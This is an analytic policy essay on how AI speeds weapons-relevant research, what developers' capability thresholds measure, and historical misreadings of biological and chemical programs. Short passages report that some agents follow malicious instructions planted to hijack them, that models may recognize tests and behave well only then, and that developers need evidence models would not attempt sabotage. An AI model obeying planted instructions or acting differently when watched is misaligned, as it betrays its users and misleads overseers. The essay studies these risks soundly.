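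### Research that never leaves the computer

Mathematics shows how fast research can go when nothing physical slows it down. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results in 722 manuscripts in October 2026. According to OpenAI, an average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. A month earlier, the company had announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. It used as many as 10,000 AI agents to produce the proof.

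DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. He asked what would limit science if reasoning became abundant, and argued that mathematics advanced first because a computer can propose an answer, work it out and check it without waiting for an experiment. One of his examples is a public table of the largest known networks of 126 different types. Between January and early October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times, across 80 of the entries. He cautioned that the table's history is incomplete and cannot prove that AI was the cause. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a similar explanation for recent progress in theoretical computer science, where programs that check proofs automatically have made results much easier to validate.

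Code-breaking and cyber attacks are the military work closest to mathematics. Someone who finds a faster way to break a cipher can try it on a message the same day, without a factory. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model the company had released. A rival with a similar model could probably turn a new idea into a usable cyber weapon quickly, so the rival's AI capability is fairly direct evidence of what it could build. It is weaker evidence of the damage the weapon would do, because defenders can use similar models to find and repair the flaws it exploits.

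### The laboratory bottleneck

A pathogen or an explosive has to work in the physical world, and AI has so far helped less there. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But as computer work became easier, physical experiments and the checking of results increasingly held them up.

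In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work.

These figures are scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Weapons laboratories may also work differently from civilian ones. But Google, which helped run the study, sells AI and had little reason to exaggerate its limits. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading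 and writing made up over half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. It warns that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress while other essential tasks remain slow.

AI may eventually ease this bottleneck too, since planning an experiment and interpreting its results both take reasoning. DeBardeleben considered this objection and replied that a model cannot use a measurement that nobody has made. Robots can make some measurements, but James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that they can still handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Electronics may be easier, because engineers can simulate a circuit accurately before building it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three working electronic devices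 that the company's newest model designed from scratch.

A simple formula shows why the share of physical work matters so much. If AI makes a share s of a project k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

New duration = old duration × (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a biological weapon would take 60 months to develop and field, 12 of them spent on computer work. AI that does the computer work ten times faster would shorten the project only to about 49 months, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below 48. Now suppose a code-breaking project would take 24 months, 20 of them spent on computer work. The same tenfold speedup would shorten it to 6 months.

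These durations are invented, and the formula may understate what AI can do because the physical work is held fixed. Good simulations can weed out bad designs before anyone builds them. DeBardeleben imagined a search for a new material in which AI agents propose 10,000 candidates and simulations narrow them to 40. The program picks six to make, and only two fit the schedule of the available instrument. The instrument still limits how fast the team can test candidates, but the team may need far fewer rounds of testing if those two are good candidates rather than guesses.

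### From a design to a fielded weapon

In a chapter mainly about nuclear deterrence in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argued that the later stages will stay slow even if AI becomes extremely capable. If AI produced a brilliant design for making drone swarms work, people would still have to set up factories and production processes and settle countless small policy questions. The armed forces would then face thousands more decisions before they could use the drones well. The people involved want different things and often keep what they know to themselves, and Fearon doubted that AI could remove these obstacles. He thought AI's most important military effects might come from making one country's defense industry far more efficient than any other's. That would probably depend more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

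Fearon allowed for exceptions in some fields, where solving a computational problem can lead almost immediately to a real-world result, such as a new drug. Hall's article suggests that he was too optimistic about drugs, since AI has not yet sped up drug discovery nearly as much as it has mathematics.

The lags matter for warning because the slow stages are often the visible ones. Fearon noted that manufacturing a chemical or biological agent on an industrial scale and delivering it are separate problems from learning how to make it, and that outsiders can detect this work more easily. An analyst who has seen only a rival's strong AI can therefore reasonably expect to see signs of a weapons program before the rival has a large arsenal. This is less reassuring if the rival needs only a small stock of a highly infectious agent. A rival might also skip some of the usual steps. The Rumsfeld Commission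 warned in 1998 that a poorer state could deploy a missile with little testing.

Los Alamos researchers Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They argued that AI makes it worthwhile to try enormous numbers of unlikely solutions whenever each one is easy to check. Their examples included detecting submarines and designing shaped charges, explosives that focus their force in one direction.

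They illustrated the economics with factoring, the mathematical problem that protects much of today's encryption. Six experts paid $20,000 a month each might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of more than a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Each AI attempt would then cost less than a dollar, so it would be worth making even with a millionth of the team's chance of success.

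The argument works only if checking a result takes little time and effort. A computer can test a factoring method exactly, but it can test a shaped charge only in a simulation, which is reliable only if someone has compared it with real explosions. Countries with long-established weapons programs have the most data from such explosions, so the same AI model might help them more than a newcomer. Generous and colleagues also cited AI's discovery of nearly 400,000 stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. But most of these were predictions, and chemists still had to make the compounds and find uses for them.

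Another of their examples shows how past trends can mislead forecasters. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the hardest protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. An analyst who extended that trend would have expected predictions to match the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, in the 2070s. AlphaFold reached that accuracy within a few years. Estimates of a rival's AI-assisted research that rely on past rates of progress could be wrong by a similar margin, at least for the parts that computers can do.

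Their point about defense is harder to answer than their point about discovery. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If AI shortened a rival's weapons project from five years to four, Fearon's lags would remain, but they would be too short to help a defender who needed ten years to respond.

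Generous and colleagues also warned against being reassured by the lack of public breakthroughs, because other countries would keep an important one secret. The warning is sensible, but secrecy is not evidence that a breakthrough exists, and as of November 2025 they knew of none that could undermine American military superiority. They still called it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries were already using AI agents, or soon would be, to produce and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in critical military technologies every week. Like American forecasts of Soviet missiles in 1960, this guess rests on what the technology allows and on an assumption about what rivals want.

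### What developers' thresholds measure

Dangerous-capability thresholds seem to offer a more specific signal than general research speed. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and a weapon with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19's.

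In its September system card, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds is closer to what a foreign intelligence service would want to know. It covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect the global balance of power, such as weapons development. For now, the company tests this threshold only on AI research, partly because ability there is easier to assess.

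Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. In September it judged Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers. If a rival's model crossed a threshold like this, analysts would have good reason to expect the rival's AI to improve faster, but they would still have to guess how that would affect the rival's weapons.

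OpenAI and Google DeepMind have drawn their lines in somewhat different places. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels:

- In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
- In cybersecurity, it reaches "High" if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.
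- In AI research, "High" is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, while "Critical" means fully automated self-improvement.

OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology in July 2025, and in cybersecurity in February 2026. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets its level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons at the point where a model helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm. It has separate levels for cyber attacks and AI research. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of these levels, but that result is now about a year old.

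Many of the tests behind these thresholds measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Uplift depends heavily on who those people are. A model that turns a science graduate into a competent technician might matter a great deal to a terrorist group, but a state with a weapons program can usually hire competent technicians. If a rival's model crosses CB-1, the main new danger may be that terrorists will get hold of it. Fearon was also slightly less worried about states than about individuals and small groups, because fear of retaliation can deter states from using biological weapons and because states have to keep their own populations from getting sick.

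CB-2 is more relevant to states, and a smaller state with money but no world-leading specialists would gain the most. Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of how many such specialists there are, and a great power probably employs some of them already. It might still want a model that let it run a secret program with fewer people, because each additional specialist could defect or talk. Analysts also watch for specialists who suddenly stop publishing or move to military institutes, so a model that crossed CB-2 could make a program harder to detect as well as easier to run.

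Developers also have good reason to act as though a threshold has been crossed before they are sure. When OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology in 2025, it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It added the safeguards for that level as a precaution, which made sense because a false alarm would mainly inconvenience some users. If a foreign government took the announcement as proof of a dangerous capability, its response might do far more damage.

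### Models that outsiders cannot fully test

A rival may have better models than the ones it has released. The model that wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts was unreleased, and outsiders learned what it could do only because the company published the results. A state planning a surprise would presumably publish nothing. Some developers discuss their unreleased models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes notes on how it covers them. But developers disclose this information only if they choose to or a law compels them.

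Even a released model may be more useful to its owner than to the public. Anthropic offers its newest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A government that controlled a developer could presumably use the developer's model without safeguards. A foreign tester who saw the public version refuse to discuss pathogens would learn little about what that government could do with the model.

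Testers can also fail to bring out abilities that a model has, a problem known as weak elicitation. A model may do much better with specialized software, more time to reason or further training on relevant data. A weapons laboratory could spend months on such improvements and use secret data, while a foreign agency testing the model might have only a few weeks and no such data. A low score may therefore well understate what the rival can get the model to do.

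High scores can mislead too. DeBardeleben noted that a model's success in searching the literature is little evidence of how well it can quantify uncertainty, and that success under one set of physical conditions may not carry over to another. An analyst who sees a high score on biology questions would need separate evidence that the model can help with a whole project, including the laboratory work.

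Open weights solve some of these problems. When a developer publishes a model's weights, foreign governments can download the model, modify it and test it for as long as they like. But everyone else can download it too, so a rival's possession of the model has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it is almost no evidence of a weapons program. The model might still make any existing secret program, in any country, more likely to succeed.

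### Judging Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The best American model did better than DeepSeek's on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work. A stranger could therefore hijack these agents, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses them but is not evidence that China could build a new weapon.

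By June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese AI models, each weeks or months after the model's release, according to *Red Lines* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

CNAS argued that the United States should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do instead of by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that could run a cyber campaign on its own would threaten the United States even if an American model were better. In CNAS's view, rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. They also obscure whether a Chinese system has reached a specific level of capability that endangers American security.

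This is largely right. If a Chinese model can break into a hospital's computers, an American model's higher score on a coding test does not protect the hospital. But an absolute measure still captures only what Smith calls gross capability. Officials also need to know how well the hospital could defend itself, which neither the absolute score nor the ranking measures.

An absolute standard also has to apply to every country. If a certain level of cyber ability is dangerous in itself, American models probably reached it first, and a British or French model at the same level would deserve the same warning. CNAS avoids this conclusion by adding a claim about the Chinese government. It accepts that any sufficiently capable AI without adequate safeguards carries some of these risks, but argues that the most significant ones come from the political system behind Chinese AI. In its view, the Communist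 Party tolerates no independent centers of power and treats AI as a tool for political control, economic dominance and great-power competition.

This is a claim about intentions, and without it the argument would apply equally to an American model with the same capabilities. The claim may well be correct. CNAS points out that China's latest five-year plan lists AI as the top frontier technology. But the plan is much better evidence that the party wants powerful AI than that it has decided to build any particular weapon.

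An analyst who distrusts the party can reasonably start with a higher estimate of the chance that China has a secret weapons program. The release of another strong Chinese model should barely change that estimate, because the party would want the model whether or not it had such a program. CNAS is more cautious about biology than about cyber attacks. It states that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, but only that they "raise concerns" about biological weapons development.

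Part of CNAS's case does not depend on what the party intends, because Chinese developers release capable models that anyone can download, and a criminal group in another country could misuse one. An absolute standard is clearly right for that danger, though it would apply equally to open models from American or European companies.

### Capability and propensity

AI developers have a similar problem with their own models. They distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do when it has the chance (its propensities). The Anthropic policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Developers can rely mostly on evidence that the models are unable to carry out such sabotage while the models are fairly weak, but as the models improve, they increasingly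 need other evidence too, including evidence that the models would not try.

Before AI, an intelligence analyst could sometimes rule out a country as a threat because it lacked the experts to design a certain weapon. As more countries acquire capable models, a lack of experts will rule out fewer of them, and analysts may have to rely more on judgments about what governments want.

Developers are much better placed to make such judgments, because they can run a model thousands of times in different situations and examine its internal workings, which nobody can do with a foreign cabinet. They are still unsure of the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low rather than very low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

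Anthropic's August risk report also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only because it has recognized a test would give its developers false reassurance, much like the reassurance Indian leaders gave American officials before India's 1998 nuclear tests.

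## What happens when defensive biological or chemical research is read as a weapons program?

A government that mistakes a rival's protective research for a weapons program may build weapons of its own or bomb the wrong factory. In at least one case, the mistake made a government more cautious instead. Such mistakes are possible because the treaties on biological and chemical weapons permit or ban much of the work according to its purpose, which outsiders can't see. Assuming that a rival's research is defensive has also been a mistake, since the Soviet Union used the same ambiguity to hide the largest biological weapons program in history.

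### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to make or keep germs and toxins unless the kind and the amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons and delivery equipment "designed" to use such germs or toxins for hostile purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

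The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a similar test. It defines a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. It also limits each country to one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents, and international inspectors visit declared sites. The biological convention has no inspectors and sets no numerical limit on quantities.

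The Biological Weapons Convention's ban does not mention research. A British draft of July 1969 would have prohibited research aimed at producing biological weapons, but American and Soviet diplomats dropped the word, as the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. They also dropped the draft's provisions for on-site verification, according to CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in November 1969, but his government's order still let scientists study the offensive aspects of germs when they needed to for defense planning.

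In 1970 Leitenberg looked for features that would separate offensive from defensive research. He thought this might be possible, but admitted that his reasoning was circular, because his judgment of any one experiment depended largely on what he already knew or suspected about the country's whole program. Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto, two critics of the American program, later examined 329 biotechnology projects that the Pentagon had funded between 1980 and 1986. They picked out 86 that seemed most clearly offensive, and thought more than half of those could help create new biological agents. Leitenberg was never able to learn their criteria. A manager of one of those projects could have defended it as vaccine research, on the grounds that nobody can trust a vaccine without knowing what would defeat it.

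### Three secret American projects

In biological defense, "threat assessment" means studying or recreating a weapon that an enemy might have, in order to learn how to defend against it. On September 4, 2001, the New York Times revealed three classified American projects of this kind:

- In Clear Vision, a contractor for the CIA rebuilt a small Soviet-designed biological bomb and tested it with harmless material to see how well it worked.
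- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small production plant from commercially available equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do the same without anyone noticing.
- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax bacteria that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine protected against it.

The Bush administration said that Jefferson, Bacchus and Clear Vision were all lawful because their purpose was defensive. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark tested this claim against the treaty's wording. He thought that Jefferson was the easiest to defend, since it prepared for a known threat, and that Bacchus was doubtful. He thought Clear Vision was the most likely to have broken the treaty, because the clause on weapons makes no exception for protective purposes. He wrote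 that a rifle is still designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. James Leonard, who had led the American negotiators, agreed that the treaty was never meant to allow delivery devices for defense.

Officials thought Clear Vision was legitimate, perhaps because the American law that implements the treaty exempts delivery systems held for peaceful purposes. A legal adviser at the State Department objected to the project and was overruled. Government lawyers who knew exactly what the project was for disagreed about whether it was legal, so a foreign analyst who knew only that the Americans had built a germ bomb could hardly have settled the question.

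Secrecy made the projects look worse. The United States had left them out of its annual declarations under the convention, and the White House official responsible for biological weapons issues had not known about two of them. That summer the administration had also rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly to protect such classified work. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, argued that if Iran had secretly run the same projects, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of a violation. He expected rivals to react to American capabilities rather than assurances, and feared a new biological arms race.

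That was a forecast, and no country is publicly known to have started a weapons program because of the three projects. The immediate reaction was mild. Germany and Australia defended the United States, while Iran and China criticized it only indirectly. But the revelations came a week before the September 11 attacks, so other governments soon turned to more urgent matters.

In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive biological research effort. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, then explained that the United States was accusing Cuba of having the "capacity and capability" to conduct such research, not of having weapons. Leitenberg replied that the same was very likely true of every country in Europe. Two years later Bolton conceded that the intelligence was problematic, but he still called Cuba a biological weapons threat.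 American officials counted about 13 countries with offensive programs in mid-2001, and Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, found that this number later fell by a quarter to a third. Some of the countries dropped from the count may have ended real programs, but others may never have had one.

### What the Soviets believed about American laboratories

Soviet fears of an American biological weapons program were correct until 1969. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 reviewed the evidence of an extensive program and called for matching preparations. The misreading began after Nixon closed the program. The United States destroyed its biological agents and munitions in front of journalists and turned some of the laboratories over to cancer research. When the Soviet health minister toured some of the former weapons buildings in August 1972, their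 conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, a biological weapons specialist, later interviewed scientists who had worked in secret Soviet laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all of them had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but military scientists and planners may have believed it.

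The usual story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the weapons work to universities and companies. It was hard to disprove because the universities and companies were making the discoveries in genetics that such work would have needed.

Soviet officers probably also misread American openness. In 1970 an American army journal led with an article about hypothetical weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet military journal would almost never have printed such an article without official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers assumed the same was true of American journals.

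American intelligence then encouraged the belief by passing Moscow false reports of a hidden biological program. It used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans, and other channels. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the Americans had been a little too clever. They ran a similar deception about nerve gas, and Wise writes in *Cassidy's Run* that it could have spurred Soviet work on more powerful agents.

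Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the Soviet program called the biological deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that, at minimum, Soviet officials appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

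It is much less clear that the false belief caused the program. Soviet leaders intensified their biological work in January 1973, around the time some of the false reports from the American deception reached them, but they had already approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, according to CISSM. The deception began in the late 1960s, so it may have influenced that earlier decision too, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

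Several people also had their own reasons to want the program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics. He supposedly said that the Party would refuse to pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas is not sure he really said it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to win funds for new weapons, and the General Staff tended to copy whatever technology the Americans had. The General Staff also worried about China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969.

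For Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, the American threat was at least partly a useful argument. Ovchinnikov could argue that the Pentagon was likely to turn genetic engineering into weapons just by pointing to American scientists' skill in the field. The most senior intelligence officers, who could see the raw reports, probably knew that the American weapons program had ended, but Zilinskas thinks they may not have told the people who planned and staffed the Soviet one. The false belief that the American program continued therefore probably did more to justify the Soviet program and keep its scientists working than to start it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine the motive for the Soviet program, and the Russian archives that might reveal it remain closed.

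The suspicion also had some basis. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003) recounts that a congressional investigation found in 1975 that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock of toxins that Nixon's decision required it to destroy. A Soviet analyst who claimed that the Americans had not destroyed everything would have been right, although a few vials were not evidence of a weapons program.

### The program that outsiders missed

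While Soviet officials exaggerated what the Americans were doing, Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet weapons program. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and violated it from the day it took effect. Much of the weapons work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian maker of medicines and vaccines.

The American government admitted in a 1970 report that it had no useful intelligence on Soviet production or stockpiles of biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. British and American intelligence then doubled their estimate of the number of Soviet facilities,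 according to Koblentz.

An analyst who gave Soviet laboratories the benefit of the doubt throughout the 1970s would have misjudged the world's most dangerous biological weapons program. But general research capability would also have been a poor guide. Soviet biology was weak because the state had for decades backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. In the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. The United States led the world in that field and had given up its biological weapons. Two countries can't establish a rule, but judging these two by the quality of their science would have made the United States seem the greater danger.

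Better evidence came from insiders and from signs of production. In 1993 an American military intelligence center compared a typical weapons plant with a legitimate one on about 40 points, including funding, building design, security and waste treatment. Leitenberg thought the list separated the two reasonably well, but it was of little use for judging research. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had defected, said that one institute's virus experiments were weapons work with a cover story about vaccines. The institute's officials said the vaccine was real, and an American army laboratory was using similar methods to make vaccines. Leitenberg concluded that nobody could resolve the dispute from the two claims alone.

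### Nerve agents the Allies did not have

Chemists at the German company IG Farben discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936 while looking for insecticides, and Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the Second World War. German scientists noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on related chemicals and inferred that the Allies were hiding their own nerve agents. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, told Hitler that the Allies probably knew about these agents and could produce far more of them than Germany.

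The second half of his warning was sound, since the American chemical industry was much larger. But the Allies did not have tabun, and wartime censors had restricted publication for other reasons, such as protecting insecticide research. Allied governments did not understand what Germany had until their troops captured it in 1945.

This mistake may have saved lives, because fear of retaliation in kind gave Germany a reason not to use its nerve agents. But historians also point to the large Allied stocks of older gases, Allied control of the air and Hitler's reported dislike of gas, so nobody can say how much difference the mistake made.

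The Allies also misjudged Germany. Hitler had forbidden the development of biological weapons, and German scientists did very little offensive work on them. Koblentz describes how Allied governments greatly exaggerated the threat and so started crash programs in both defensive and offensive biological warfare. The Allies thought they had to catch up, whereas the Germans thought their enemy was ahead and could retaliate. A false alarm can therefore lead to restraint or to a build-up, depending partly on whether leaders think there is still time to compete.

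### The Al-Shifa strike

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which American officials believed was helping al-Qaida develop chemical weapons. The main evidence was a soil sample secretly collected near the plant. The CIA said it contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Officials also cited connections between the plant, Sudan's military industry and Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Sudan until 1996.

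Much of the case for the strike soon collapsed. Officials had said that the plant was heavily guarded and sold no medicines, but it made drugs for people and animals, and foreign visitors had toured it. The officials also had not known that the businessman Salah Idris had bought it five months earlier. The United States froze his bank accounts, then released them in 1999 rather than defend the freeze in court. A chemist Idris hired found no trace of the suspect chemical at the site, though Idris had an interest in that result and the missiles had already destroyed the building. No public evidence has since confirmed that the plant made or stored chemical weapons. Several of the officials involved continued to defend the strike.

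Some officials had doubted the intelligence beforehand. Koblentz quotes an account of the meeting at which Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what they would say if they spared the plant and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. Berger was reasoning in a similar way to Cheney three years before Cheney's remark about a 1% chance. His question was fair, but it left out what the government would say if it bombed the plant and the plant turned out to make only medicine.

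The soil sample was at least a program indicator, and a second sample confirming it might have made it a strong one. The plant's ability to handle chemicals would have meant almost nothing on its own, because every drug factory has it.

### Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine

For decades before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian officials and state media accused the United States of secret biological weapons work. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (Leitenberg, 2021) gives a long chronology of these false claims, many of them about laboratories in former Soviet republics, notably Georgia. The laboratories are real, and most of them once had links to the Soviet weapons program, but the United States later paid to convert them into public health centers. A reader who learns that the Pentagon funds a laboratory with dangerous pathogens in a country on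 Russia's border could easily find the accusation plausible.

In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, its defense ministry said it had found evidence of an American military biological program there. The Pentagon said it had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites, to make them safer and better at detecting disease. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

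Russia then used the convention's own procedures to call a formal consultative meeting of the member states, held in Geneva that September, which ended without agreement. In October it filed a complaint with the Security Council, the first by any state under the convention, and proposed an international investigation. On November 2 only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Russian officials have kept repeating the claims. General Igor Kirillov, who had presented many of them, died in a bomb attack in Moscow in December 2024, and his successor has also made the claims.

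Leitenberg thinks the Russian government knows its accusations are false. He told The Dispatch he had no doubt that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping knew a similar charge in one of their joint statements was untrue. This is an inference about what they believe, but Russia's conduct supports it. In 2018 Russia declined an invitation to join foreign experts on a visit to the Georgian laboratory it had accused most often. A government that feared a weapons program in a neighboring country would have had strong reason to go. Russia's use of the convention's procedures is some evidence that it believes the accusations, although those procedures also gave it a prominent place to repeat them.

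Sincere fear usually shows in what a government does privately, such as funding a secret countermeasure, while propaganda is meant for an audience. The two can also mix. Some of the officers who ordered the KGB's briefings in the 1970s probably regarded them as propaganda, while some of the scientists who listened probably believed them. A Russian officer who has heard claims about American laboratories for twenty years may well believe them, and could one day write his government's estimates.

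### What would carry over to AI-assisted biology

The purpose test would be even harder to apply to work done with AI. A defense institute might ask a model how a pathogen could change to escape a vaccine in order to prepare a better one, and a weapons institute might ask the same question. The three American projects each involved a physical thing that lawyers could argue about, such as a bomb, a production plant or a bacterial strain. A design that stays on a computer might not break the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would still alarm a rival who heard about it.

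Safety measures could also look suspicious. Anthropic, for example, reserves the full biological abilities of its newest model for approved organizations. A foreign analyst could see this as much like the gap in American journals that misled the German chemists. If developers published everything, the analyst would have less reason to suspect a secret program, but terrorists would have the knowledge too.

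The Soviet claim that American weapons work had moved into universities and companies could be applied to AI with little change. Private companies build the leading American models, and some of them work with the armed forces, so a rival country could easily imagine that the weapons work had moved there. Like Ovchinnikov, a scientist in the rival country who wants money for AI might also find that the quickest way to get it is to describe what American AI could do for the Pentagon.

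Evidence from outside the computer would still help. Smithson (2025) uses the covert Soviet and Iraqi programs as a guide to what reveals a hidden program. A state that wanted a large stock of a biological agent would still have to make, store and test it. But AI could greatly increase the amount of ambiguous research. Piller and Yamamoto had 329 projects to sort through. The scientists of one large country might ask their models thousands of biology questions every day, and outsiders would see almost none of them.

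In the 1970s, American intelligence could at least have stopped sending Moscow false reports. A government today has less control over what its rivals hear about its AI, because the companies that build the models advertise the models' capabilities in biology to customers and investors.

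## When have states attacked a latent capability, and what did it achieve?

Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants. None of the three countries had a nuclear weapon, and there was no public proof that any had decided to build one. The raid on Syria seems to have ended its nuclear effort. Iraq responded with a larger, secret program. As far as anyone knows, Iran still has enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs, and inspectors have not seen it for a year and a half.

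### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Reactors produce plutonium, so Osirak offered Iraq a possible route to a bomb, although Iraq had no large plant for separating the plutonium. Iraq's intentions were less clear. It had never made peace with Israel, and Israeli leaders doubted that a country with so much oil wanted the reactor for science. But Iraq had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and it let the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites.

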